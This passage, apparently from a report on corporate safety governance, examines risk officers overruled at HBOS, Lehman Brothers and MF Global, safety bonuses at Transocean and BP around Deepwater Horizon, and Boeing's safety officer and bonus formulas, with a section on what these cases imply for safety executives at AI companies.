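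Appointing a weak officer could also encourage other managers to be less careful without giving the bank a useful check, while a powerful officer could do enough to make up for it. In that case, all three studies could be right about the banks they examined. A better test would measure the officer's power and the behaviour of other managers in the same banks, before and after an appointment.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The 2010 figure of 0.62 standard deviations would be a large effect, but the later estimates look much smaller. Balasubramanyan and her colleagues measured tail risk the same way as the 2012 manuscript and found a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. On that basis, a reduction of 5.4 to 13.2 percent is only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the later figures are a safer guide to what a bank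 might gain.

The reporting line may matter separately from rank and pay. According to a summary by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns during the crisis, in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. This fits the idea that access to directors helps, but a board that wants to hear from its risk officer may also be more careful in other ways, and good share returns don't necessarily mean low risk.

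The Dodd-Frank test can't show whether access to the board helps. The Federal Reserve's rule required risk officers to report to the board's risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from the banks' filings whether the officers did. Even an officer who formally reports to the committee may see its members only a few times a year, with the chief executive in the room.

### From banks to AI companies

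The banking evidence gives little reason to expect that an AI company will become safer merely because a law or voluntary code requires it to name a responsible executive. The executive's rank, pay and access to the board, which indicate the role's power, are more promising things to ask about, and outsiders could record them if AI companies published them.

Ellul and Yerramilli's index would need changes to suit AI companies. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic would score very highly for rank, but the index would not measure the conflict between his safety and research roles. The pay measure would also be a problem, because the later version excludes the risk officer's share and option awards. Including them would show how much an AI company values the executive, but it would also give a higher score to executives with more to gain from growth.

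Licensing seems at least as likely in AI companies as in banks, because it doesn't depend on the safety executive's training or beliefs. A product team that knows a safety group will test its model may itself spend less time looking for dangerous behaviour. A company could check for this by secretly planting known faults in test versions of a model and recording which team finds them. If product teams found fewer faults after the safety group grew, the company would have reason to worry, even if the safety group found more.

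The pursuit of risk-adjusted returns is probably less of a danger at AI companies for now. The banks' risk officers came from a profession that had learned to promote itself as a source of profit, whereas many AI safety executives have researched how AI could cause harm. But their view of the job could change as the risk officers' did, especially if companies promote the ones who help products launch on time. Safety staff might then treat the capability thresholds in a company's rules as limits to work right up to. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, as banks' models missed rare losses, the company would have little safety margin left.

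The methods used to measure risk at banks are much harder to transfer to AI companies. Researchers get about 250 observations a year from a bank's share price, which usually reflects any loss large enough to threaten the bank. An AI company's share price could rise while the danger to outsiders increased. Share prices have a similar fault in banking, because taxpayers and other banks may bear part of the cost of a failure, but shareholders at least lose heavily when a bank fails because of its own bad loans.

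There are also too few AI companies to measure the effect of a safety executive. Four banks were not enough to test the effect of a required risk officer, and the Future of Life Institute's safety index covers only nine AI companies. Even if a new law forced half of them to appoint a safety executive, differences in their models, customers and finances could easily hide the effect.

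## Banks: what happened to risk officers who objected

Risk officers at HBOS, Lehman Brothers and MF Global warned that their firms were taking too much risk, and all three lost their posts. Each firm later collapsed or needed a rescue. The official inquiries that followed made public far more about these disputes than the statistical studies could capture. None of the three inquiries proved beyond doubt that the officer lost the job because of the objection.

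### Paul Moore at HBOS

Moore became head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, in 2002. He oversaw managers' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the British regulator. He reported to the finance chief, Mike Ellis, according to the memo Moore sent to members of Parliament, *Paul Moore's memo in full* (2009).

Moore says he warned directors that the bank was growing too fast. He later described its strategy as "grow assets at all costs", The Independent reported. According to the journalist Fraser, Moore maintains that the chief executive, James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004 after Moore presented research to the board and its audit committee. Jo Dawson, a manager from the bank's sales side, took over group risk. Moore complained that she had never worked as a risk manager.

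Crosby told a parliamentary commission that HBOS had not removed Moore for challenging the bank, according to Herald Scotland. Moore disputed that his job had become redundant, because the regulator required the bank to fill it. That requirement weakens the bank's account but does not refute it, since HBOS could have reorganized and given the same duties to someone else.

HBOS commissioned the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's report of April 2005 rejected Moore's claim. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, it found that he had not lost his post for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". Crosby called the report completely independent. Moore told the Sunday Herald that KPMG should not have judged his allegations because it was also the bank's auditor. KPMG earned fees from HBOS and had approved its accounts, which gave it reason not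 to find serious faults in the bank, though its conclusion could still be right.

Official findings later supported Moore's view of the bank more than his account of the dismissal. Compliance Monitor noted that the FSA had known of weaknesses in HBOS's risk management since the end of 2002. In December 2004, a month after Moore says Crosby fired him, the FSA found that the group risk department still lacked the influence it needed. The parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the department had been weak by design. But the bank's largest losses came from corporate lending, while much of Moore's work concerned retail sales and compliance. He may have been right that HBOS was growing recklessly even if he had not identified the loans that would ruin it.

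HBOS kept expanding. It needed government capital in October 2008, and Lloyds TSB then took it over. Moore's memo became public in February 2009, more than four years after he lost his post. Crosby, who had left HBOS in 2006, was by then deputy chairman of the FSA. He resigned from the regulator almost at once, as *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* reported.

### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

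Antoncic, a former Federal Reserve economist, ran risk management at the American investment bank Lehman Brothers. She told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, that she had warned against taking on too much risk while senior managers pushed for growth.

In late 2006, Lehman's management decided to disregard the firm's limit on the size of any single transaction because the limit had kept the firm out of profitable deals, according to testimony by Valukas (2010), the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy. Lehman then completed dozens of transactions far above the limit. When the firm exceeded its other risk limits, it raised them, Courthouse News reported from the same hearing.

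In September 2007 Lehman moved Antoncic to a new post dealing with governments and financial officials. The finance chief, Chris O'Meara, took over risk management. His earlier jobs at Lehman included controller and head of expense management, according to RTTNews' *Lehman shifts CFO Chris O'Meara to head global risk management*. Antoncic kept a senior title but no longer had any say over the firm's positions. Lehman could present the change as a sensible use of her experience at the Federal Reserve.

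Management had abandoned the transaction limit while she was still in charge of risk, so replacing her did not cause the worst decisions. The risk department had about 450 professionals by 2008, but she had lacked the power to make the business obey a limit that its leaders wanted to break. By the summer of 2007 some executives doubted that Lehman could fund everything it had promised to buy. One of them, Ian Lowitt, wrote: "In case we ever forget; this is why one has concentration limits". Lehman filed for bankruptcy in September 2008.

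### Michael Roseman at MF Global

MF Global, a commodities broker, created the post of global chief risk officer after a trader lost $141 million overnight in 2008. Roseman took the job that August. In March 2010 Jon Corzine, a former head of Goldman Sachs and governor of New Jersey, became chief executive. The company had lost money for three straight years, and Corzine needed profits to pay for turning it into an investment bank.

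He found them in the government bonds of financially weak European countries. MF Global bought the bonds and used them as collateral for loans that lasted until the bonds matured. Accounting rules treated this as a sale, so the company could record a profit immediately and take the bonds off its balance sheet. But it would still lose money if a government defaulted, and its lenders could demand more cash at any time.

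The table combines figures from the *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012), the House Financial Services Committee's *Staff Report* (2012) and Financial Advisor's *Corzine blamed for putting MF Global on path to disaster*, which summarized a report by the bankruptcy trustee Louis Freeh.

| Date | European bonds | The risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | Under $0.5 billion held | Roseman reports to the chief executive |
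| June and July 2010 | Limit of $1 billion | Roseman warns about defaults, then agrees the limit with Corzine |
| September 2010 | $1.5 to $2 billion held, and the board approves $4 billion | Roseman also warns about cash demands, and Corzine hires a firm to find a new risk officer |
| November 2010 | Limit of $4.75 billion | Roseman presents his worst cases to the board, and Corzine tells him to report to the chief operating officer |
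| January 2011 | Limit unchanged | Michael Stockman replaces Roseman |
| August 2011 | $8.3 billion held | Stockman has advised hedging |

At the November meeting, some directors called Roseman's scenarios implausible and doubted that all the lenders would demand cash at the same time. The board approved the higher limit on condition that it would review it early in 2011, by which time Roseman had lost his post.

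Corzine said he needed someone "more fully attuned to the broker-dealer side of our business". Roseman told Congress that he fully disagreed with this description of his background. He did not claim to know why Corzine replaced him, but thought his views on risk had played a part, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *The Collapse of MF Global, Part 2* (2012). The timing fits both explanations. The search for a successor began in the month the dispute became serious, but Corzine was also changing the company's business and replacing other senior managers.

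The report, which Republican staff wrote about a prominent Democrat, concluded that the new reporting line "effectively sidelined" Roseman and deprived the board of an independent view. The claim about the board seems overstated, because Roseman testified that it knew the risks, and Stockman also had access to the directors. The directors heard the objection and sided with the chief executive, who also chaired the board.

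Stockman's starting salary was $300,000, while Roseman was earning $350,000 when he left. Stockman considered the bonds an acceptable risk for his first few months, but in July 2011 he began urging the company to reduce or hedge them. By his account, the board then decided to stop buying and let the existing bonds mature. According to Freeh's report, management ignored his advice and looked for more cash to support the trades. Both accounts could be partly right if the company stopped buying but refused to hedge. Corzine's team had chosen Stockman, but he came to share much of Roseman's concern, and by then the holdings were far larger.

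MF Global went bankrupt on October 31, 2011, leaving its customers $1.6 billion short. None of the bonds had defaulted by the time Stockman testified the following February, so Corzine had so far been right that they wouldn't. The company ran out of cash because a quarterly loss and credit downgrades frightened its lenders and customers. Directors had dismissed a similar danger as implausible.

### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

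Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, so there was nobody in that role to overrule. The bank had $212 billion in assets, well above the size at which American rules require a chief risk officer. Depositors withdrew their money in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of the bank's bonds.

In its review that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage basic risks, and its own supervisors for acting too slowly. Managers had changed the assumptions in a risk model, which made the danger from rising interest rates look smaller. Senior executives' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measures of risk.

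The vacancy may explain part of the slow response, but it doesn't explain the original exposure, because the bank bought many of the bonds before 2022. The board's risk committee was also supposed to provide a check, but according to Wishnick's *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, it tolerated breaches of internal controls and approved transactions that increased the exposure. The bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

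### Objections that succeeded

Inquiries follow bank failures, so they mostly find objections that did not work. Suppose risk officers at 100 banks each make a serious objection, and 50 of the banks accept it. If 10 of the banks that refused later fail, along with one that accepted, investigators will find an overruled officer in 10 of the 11 failures. Readers of their reports could conclude that objecting almost never works, although half of the objections succeeded. They would also never hear about the other 40 overruled officers, some of whom were probably wrong.

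One of the better documented successes was at Goldman Sachs. In December 2006, after about ten days of mortgage losses, the finance chief, David Viniar, called traders and risk managers together, and they decided to reduce the firm's exposure to risky home loans. Goldman lost much less than its competitors in the crisis, though some of the losses fell on its clients. The public learned of the decision through a scandal. Goldman had sold mortgage securities to clients while betting against those securities, and a Senate subcommittee looking into this published emails that show the decision being made.

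Viniar oversaw risk as well as finance, and was senior enough to change the traders' plans himself. Moore worked under a finance chief and had to persuade other people to act. Seniority like Viniar's is hard to create by rule, and many banks now expect risk officers to rely on persuasion. Eric Holmquist, a former risk officer at Customers Bank, told Banking Dive that risk officers should lead "by influence, not by authority". He recalled managers agreeing with him when he said a proposal did not fit the bank's strategy. He did not name a particular decision, which is typical of the evidence from risk officers whose objections succeeded.

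### Naming the person responsible

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes named executives personally answerable for parts of the business. Regulators must approve each of these executives, including the chief risk officer, and the bank must write down what each one is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can punish the responsible executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

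This gives a risk officer a stronger reason to object and to record the objection. It also gives the chief executive a reason to listen, since a written warning could later become evidence. But regulatory approval does not protect an officer's job. Moore lost his post even though the FSA had approved him for two required functions under an earlier system.

In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague. He kept his job. The fine may have discouraged other executives from trying to identify whistleblowers, but it was small compared with the pay of a large bank's chief executive.

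The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. Most of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. That evidence is weak because it rests largely on what firms say about themselves, and banks have little reason to tell their supervisor that its rules don't work. A better test would be whether risk officers with a recorded objection lost their posts less often after 2016 than before.

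### Deferral and clawback in practice

Deferral and clawback of bonuses affect the chief executive's incentives in a dispute with a risk officer. From 2015, British rules made senior bankers' bonuses subject to clawback for at least seven years. No such rule applied to Crosby, who voluntarily gave up part of his pension after the 2013 parliamentary report.

In 2017, Wells Fargo's board clawed back a further $75 million from two former leaders over the bank's sham accounts. It acted after a public scandal, years after the press first reported the sales pressure. Directors who approved a strategy may be slow to punish the executives who carried it out, so the threat of clawback is weaker than one would expect from the rules.

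In 2025 British regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses, partly to help banks compete for staff. That leaves less time for hidden dangers to emerge before a bank pays the bonus. The bank can still try to recover the money afterwards, but that is harder than withholding it.

Deferred bonuses can also discourage a risk officer from objecting, if the bank can cancel them when it dismisses someone. OpenAI once had similar leverage over departing employees through their equity.

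### Who can dismiss the risk officer

When James Lam, a risk consultant, chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he sought a written rule barring the chief executive from hiring or firing the chief risk officer, or changing the officer's pay, without the committee's approval, according to Banking Dive. European Union banking law adopted in 2013 requires board approval before a bank removes its head of risk.

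Such a rule would have forced Corzine to defend Roseman's removal to directors who had just heard Roseman's warnings. The directors might well have agreed to the removal, since they had already approved every increase Corzine requested. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk committee itself tolerated the breaches.

Wishnick argues that the Federal Reserve has left risk committees at American banks too focused on shareholders' interests and not focused enough on the public's. He suggests changing the committees' formal duties and their members' pay, and taking action against individual directors who knowingly let a bank exceed its limits. He acknowledges that this could make directors harder to recruit and reduce the information they receive. Managers might tell a risk committee less if its members could be personally punished for what they knew.

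## Transocean and BP: safety scores in bonuses around Deepwater Horizon

Silicon Valley Bank's executive pay included no measure of risk, but Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, based a quarter of its executives' target bonus on safety. Those executives still earned part of the safety money in 2010, the year the company's rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while drilling a well for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion, on April 20, killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and oil leaked from the well for nearly three months.

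In spring 2011, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by its own statistics. Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) reported that the company paid its five top executives $898,282 in bonuses.

### The bonus formula

Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual report, sets out how the bonuses were calculated. Each executive had a target bonus. For the chief executive, Steven Newman, it equaled his salary of $900,000. Each measure could pay between 0 and 200 percent of its share of the target.

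| Measure | Weight | Target | Result | Score | Share of target bonus earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2%, cut to 0 | 0 |
| Potential severity rate | 12.5% | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 16.8% |
| Cash flow after a charge for capital | 50% | $1.05 billion | $226 million | 0 | 0 |
| Net cost of new rigs | 10% | $685 million | $793 million | 0 | 0 |
| New business software | 15% | Several | Near the maximum | 187% | 28% |
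| Total | 100% | | | | 44.8% |

The filing gives the software score as 173 percent, but the component scores it lists work out to about 187 percent, the figure needed to reach the total. The executives therefore earned more for installing software than for safety, and they lost far more because of weak cash flow than because of the deaths.

The injury rate is the total recordable incident rate, which Hallowell and colleagues found to have no discernible association with deaths. It is the number of injuries and illnesses that need more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. Transocean devised the potential severity rate itself. Managers gave each incident points for the harm it could have caused, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and the company divided the total by hours worked.

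### Why nine deaths barely moved the score

A death adds no more to the injury rate than a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 149 incidents, and the nine deaths made up 6 percent of them.

The severity rate gives a death more weight, but not enough to change a large fleet's total much. If each of the nine deaths scored the full 30 points, they accounted for 270 of the 7,133 points from incidents in 2010, or less than 4 percent. Transocean could have had another 18 deaths and still met its target. Before the directors intervened, the nine deaths lowered the two safety scores enough to cut about 6 percent of the target bonus, or roughly $52,000 for Newman.

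Scoring potential harm lets a company learn from near misses, but Transocean's scale stopped at 30, even for an incident that could have killed a whole crew. The managers responsible for a rig also proposed the points for its incidents, subject to company review, so they had some influence over their own record.

Transocean's claim of a best year for safety depended partly on a change in method. The company had tracked the severity rate only since 2007, and in 2009 it stopped reducing an incident's points for mitigating factors.

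| Year | Injury rate | Severity rate | Transocean employees killed | Executives' bonus, as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 (43.5 by the later method) | 2 | 87.4% on average |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | 44.8% |

Over these three years the injury rate improved steadily while deaths rose. Three years are too few to establish a trend in deaths, but they show that a board relying on the injury rate could badly misjudge safety.

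### What the directors changed

Transocean's directors could override the formula and did so in all three years. They cancelled the safety part of the 2008 bonus, largely because of the deaths, and the entire 2009 bonus, after fatal accidents in four regions within a short time. For 2010, Newman recommended cancelling only the half of the safety score that came from the injury rate, and the directors agreed. This lowered the total bonus from about 57 to 44.8 percent of the target, which would have cost Newman about $107,000.

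It is hard to see why the executives lost their entire bonuses over four deaths but much less over nine. The directors could have argued that accidents in four regions reveal more about senior management than one explosion on a well that another company was in charge of, but they did not make that argument in the filing. According to Fortune, the company had said that withholding the 2009 bonuses would strengthen executives' incentive to prevent further deaths. The explosion followed within months. One accident can't prove that the penalty had no effect, but the directors had to correct the formula three years in a row, so it was probably measuring the wrong thing.

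The penalty was also small compared with the executives' other pay. Newman's long-term share awards for 2010 had a target value of $5.4 million, so safety determined about 3 percent of his target pay. In November 2010, seven months after the explosion, the directors gave three other executives share awards worth $600,000 to $800,000 each to encourage them to stay.

Falling share prices may have hurt the executives more than the bonus decision did. In February 2010 they received options to buy shares at $83.32, but by October the shares were trading at about $64, so the options were not worth exercising then. None of the share awards described in the filing depended on safety. The executives lost money because the disaster was large enough to frighten investors, and they would not have lost any in an equally careless year without an explosion.

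Under public criticism, the five executives announced in April 2011 that they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the families of the 11 dead. The bonuses totaled more than $250,000, and the fund divided its money equally among the families (Offshore, 2011). Newman apologized in a statement carried by gCaptain, saying the company had never meant to diminish the effect of the deaths on the families. Barr (2011) complained in *Transocean’s safety-bonus buffoonery* that the executives were returning only a fraction of the money. They kept up to about $650,000 between them, most of it awarded for the software.

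The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American listed companies tell investors, questioned Transocean for much of 2011. A letter from Transocean (2011) in August shows that SEC staff asked for the basis of the "best year" claim and why the directors had paid safety bonuses for 2010. In November they asked again for a comparison between Deepwater Horizon's severity rate and those of about 130 other rigs, according to a second letter from Transocean (2011). The amended report replaced the "best year" claim with a statement that both rates had fallen. It gave the range for individual rigs, from zero to 677.7, without naming the rig at the top. Outsiders can reconstruct the bonus in such detail largely because of the SEC's repeated questions.

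### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers distinguish two kinds of industrial safety. Personal safety concerns accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety concerns releases of dangerous materials or energy, such as fires, explosions and blowouts, which can kill many people at once. Personal injuries are frequent, but even a large company may go decades without a major explosion.

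Personal safety and process safety depend on different work, so success in one does not imply success in the other. Handrails, gloves and careful lifting reduce injuries. Process safety depends on the design of the equipment, inspections for corrosion, working alarms and people who know what a strange pressure reading means. A company can neglect all of these for years without anyone getting hurt.

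Deepwater Horizon had an excellent personal safety record. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that made a worker miss work. That evening, staff of both companies misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. An injury rate does not reflect a mistake like this until someone is hurt as a result.

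### What the Baker panel had told BP

BP had received a detailed warning about this three years earlier. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review, and BP set up an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel included a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a union safety specialist and several engineers.

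The panel visited BP's five American refineries, interviewed staff from the plants to head office, surveyed the workforce and sent in technical consultants. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concluded that BP had improved personal safety considerably but had not emphasized process safety. Before the explosion, BP had judged both mainly by injury rates. The falling rates gave it "a false sense of confidence" that it was controlling the risk of a major accident.

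BP had better information but used it poorly. It tracked some measures relevant to process safety without understanding or accepting what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. Auditors found the same faults repeatedly, equipment inspections were overdue, and staff probably reported too few near misses. Managers combined the figures as they passed them up the company, and the reports that reached the head of the refining division no longer showed which refinery had the problem.

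Baker and colleagues also found that BP had many process safety staff but no senior process safety leader dedicated to refining. BP gave plant managers wide freedom without defining what it expected of them on process safety, and it had not shown that it held executives accountable for results. The panel did not find enough evidence to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

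The panel recommended ten changes, including clear accountability at every level of management and an independent monitor reporting to the board for at least five years. It also asked BP to combine lagging indicators, which count failures such as leaks and fires, with leading indicators, such as the share of critical inspections that are overdue, which show the condition of the safeguards before anything fails. Overdue inspections happen often enough to count, which explosions do not, and they have an obvious connection with explosions that sprained ankles lack.

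The panel's evidence is limited because it studied only BP's refineries, not offshore drilling, and its terms of reference excluded assigning blame for past accidents. But the panel said it was "under no illusion" that the faults were limited to BP. Transocean's 2010 formula, which had no direct measure of well control, the drilling industry's most important form of process safety, suggests that the panel was right.

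### BP after the spill

BP's first large organizational response was a new safety and operational risk division, which Bob Dudley, the incoming chief executive, announced in September 2010. Mark Bly, who had led BP's internal investigation of the explosion, ran the division and reported directly to Dudley. The division placed its own specialists in BP's operating units, where they could audit the work and intervene in it. Unlike a safety manager who answers to a plant manager, these specialists had a boss outside the business they were checking.

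Bly's division had more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but Dudley, the chief executive, could still overrule or replace Bly, so the division's authority in a dispute over a major project depended on Dudley's support. In the years after the explosion, he had strong reasons to support the division because he needed to convince regulators and the public that BP had changed. It is harder for a division like this to keep that support ten years later, under a chief executive who did not live through the disaster.

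BP also added counts of process safety events, such as serious leaks, to the scorecard for its directors' bonuses. This addresses part of the panel's criticism, but leaks are still a lagging indicator, and managers may have some discretion over how to classify them.

The number of serious process safety events that BP reported fell in the first years after the spill, but several other changes could explain the fall. BP sold many of its operations to pay for the damage, including the Texas City refinery in 2013, so it had fewer sites where leaks could occur. American regulators tightened the rules for offshore drilling, and BP's 2012 plea agreement with the US government required an outside process safety monitor. No public evidence separates the effect of the bonus scorecard or of Bly's division from those of these other changes.

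The improvement was also incomplete. In September 2022 a fire at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. In 2007 the panel had found too little trust and open communication between managers and workers at three refineries, and Toledo was the only one of the three where it reported no sign of improvement. The fire came 15 years later, so it may have had nothing to do with that weakness.

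### Non-financial measures at other companies

Many large companies now tie part of executive pay to environmental, social or governance (ESG) goals, a category that includes workplace safety. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) found that slightly more than half of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, used such goals in their chief executives' pay in 2020.

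Bebchuk and Tallarita raise two objections to such goals. First, the goals usually cover only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, so under the multitask model they may draw effort away from everything else that matters to those groups. Second, companies disclose so little that outsiders can almost never tell whether the goals motivate executives or just increase their pay. Both objections apply to Transocean. Its score covered injuries to workers but not oil spilled into the sea, and shareholders learned how the severity rate worked only after the SEC asked questions.

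But their study examines only how companies design pay. *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) examines what happens afterwards. It compares S&P 500 companies before and after they added social and environmental criteria to executive pay, using data from 2004 to 2013. After adding the criteria, companies had lower emissions, more environmental patents and a higher market value.

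Those companies chose when to add the criteria, so a change in the board's attitude could explain both the new bonus and the improvement, as with banks that strengthened their risk functions. Even if the bonuses caused the improvement, cutting emissions is much easier to reward than preventing disasters, because a factory emits something every day and the measured quantity is close to the harm. A driller that wants the same advantage has to base bonuses on things it can observe every week, such as whether crews pass unannounced well-control drills and whether emergency equipment for sealing the well works when inspectors test it.

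## Boeing: a chief safety officer and a rewritten bonus formula

Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner had killed 346 people. In 2024, after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight, it gave safety and quality more weight in its executives' bonus formula, then reduced that weight a year later. At an aircraft factory, a board can count things like unfinished jobs and hours of rework each week. An oil well offers far fewer such measures, so Boeing had a better chance than Transocean of rewarding careful work.

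### Pressure on the engineers

Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. In a September 2020 report on its investigation, the Democratic majority on the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee concluded that competition from Airbus's A320neo had put the MAX programme under great financial pressure, and that managers had tried hard to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing also wanted airlines to adopt the MAX without training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if such training proved necessary. That gave managers a reason to treat the new software as a minor change.

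The pressure extended to Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, urged the head of the programme to stop the production line because tired workers were rushing to catch up. Boeing kept it running. Investigators did not trace either crash to factory work, but the door plug failure began in the same factory five years later.

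Executives' bonuses rewarded the same priorities. Boeing first added an operational element to its annual bonus score in 2021, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), so before then the score depended only on financial results. In the three years to 2018, the company returned $31.9 billion to shareholders. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, earned about $13 million in cash incentives for 2018, the year of the first crash. The bonuses may not have caused any particular engineering decision, because executives who owned shares and were losing orders to Airbus would have wanted the MAX quickly even without bonuses.

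### The chief aerospace safety officer

In 2019 Boeing's directors set up an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board and moved all the company's engineers under the chief engineer. Boeing created the post of chief safety officer later, less than a week after it agreed to strengthen its safety oversight in a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department, according to Bloomberg News' *Boeing Creates Chief Safety Officer Job in Wake of Max Crashes* (2021). The first chief safety officer, Mike Delaney, was a long-serving engineering executive who sat on the executive council but reported to the chief engineer.

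When Delaney retired in March 2025, Don Ruhmann succeeded him. By then the chief aerospace safety officer reported directly to the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, according to UK Aviation News' *Boeing appoints new chief aerospace safety officer*. Ruhmann had previously led design and certification work on the newest versions of the 737 MAX and on the 777-9, FlightGlobal reported. He therefore knows those aircraft well, but he also oversees the safety of designs he helped produce.

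The safety officer is mainly responsible for Boeing's safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and deciding what to do about them. The officer briefs the Aerospace Safety Committee at every regular meeting and the full board at least twice a year. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2023) also describes weekly safety reviews that bring together the heads of the business units, the chief engineer and FAA staff. But the business heads decide which risks go to the chief executive's own safety reviews, so the officer's access to the board matters because the officer can raise risks there that they leave out.

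Boeing's descriptions of the chief safety officer's post mention no power to stop a production line or a delivery. The strongest powers in the safety office belong to the more than 1,000 employees who act for the FAA and can withhold an approval that an aircraft needs. Their unit has been part of the office since a 2021 reorganization separated it from the design engineers. The safety officer can't make these decisions for them, because the law requires them to act independently of Boeing in this work.

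An expert panel set up under a 2020 law found that the reorganization had reduced interference with these employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and the ranking that decides whom Boeing furloughs first (*Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, FAA, 2024). An employee who refused to approve a design might therefore be penalized at the next salary review.

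### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off at 14,830 feet. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts holding the plug in place were missing before the flight. Workers at Renton had opened the plug on September 18, 2023, to repair rivets, without creating the required record. Somebody closed it the next day, when none of the specialists who were supposed to do this were at work. Because there was no record, no inspector checked the plug. It then moved gradually upward over successive flights until it came off.

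According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the probable cause of the blowout was Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers. Michigan Public (2025) reported that even one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, and that investigators never learned who closed the plug.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system, Delaney's main responsibility, had been inadequate for the two years before the accident and had not identified risks before they caused harm. It also criticized the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" faults in how workers removed parts. The missing record was therefore an example of a known problem that a working safety system should have treated as a high priority.

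### What employees told the panel

The expert panel had nearly finished its work when the door plug blew out. It had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and interviewed more than 250 people from Boeing and the FAA, from line workers to a director. The panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Managers presented policies, training and slogans, but many employees did not know about the safety culture programme or what it was for, and many doubted that the new safety system would last.

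Part of the gap came from the way Boeing introduced the system. The panel thought the manuals were written to satisfy regulators and did not explain to ordinary employees what they had to do. Boeing counted how many people completed the training but did not measure whether they could apply it. Some employees doubted they could report problems without punishment, and the manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion might also investigate that employee's safety report.

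The panel's evidence is limited because the panel did not publish what share of interviewees held each view, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also found improvements, including more practical training and a scheme in which employees teach colleagues about the safety system. Still, its findings fit the door plug case, in which workers did not follow a removal procedure that Boeing had not adequately explained. Boeing later halved the length of the document governing removals to make it clearer. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

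### Three bonus formulas in three years

Product safety had been a small part of Boeing's bonus formula since 2021. The panel calculated that it accounted for about 4 percent of the 2022 award. The table shows the later weights, including those for 2024, which come from *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024).

| Year | Financial results | Operations | What the operations score covered |
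|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | 100% | None | — |
| 2023 | 75% | 25% | Product safety and other goals |
| 2024, Commercial Airplanes | 40% | 60% | Safety and quality |
| 2024, defence and services | 75% | 25% | Safety and quality |
| 2025 | 80% | 20% | Safety, and progress on major programmes |

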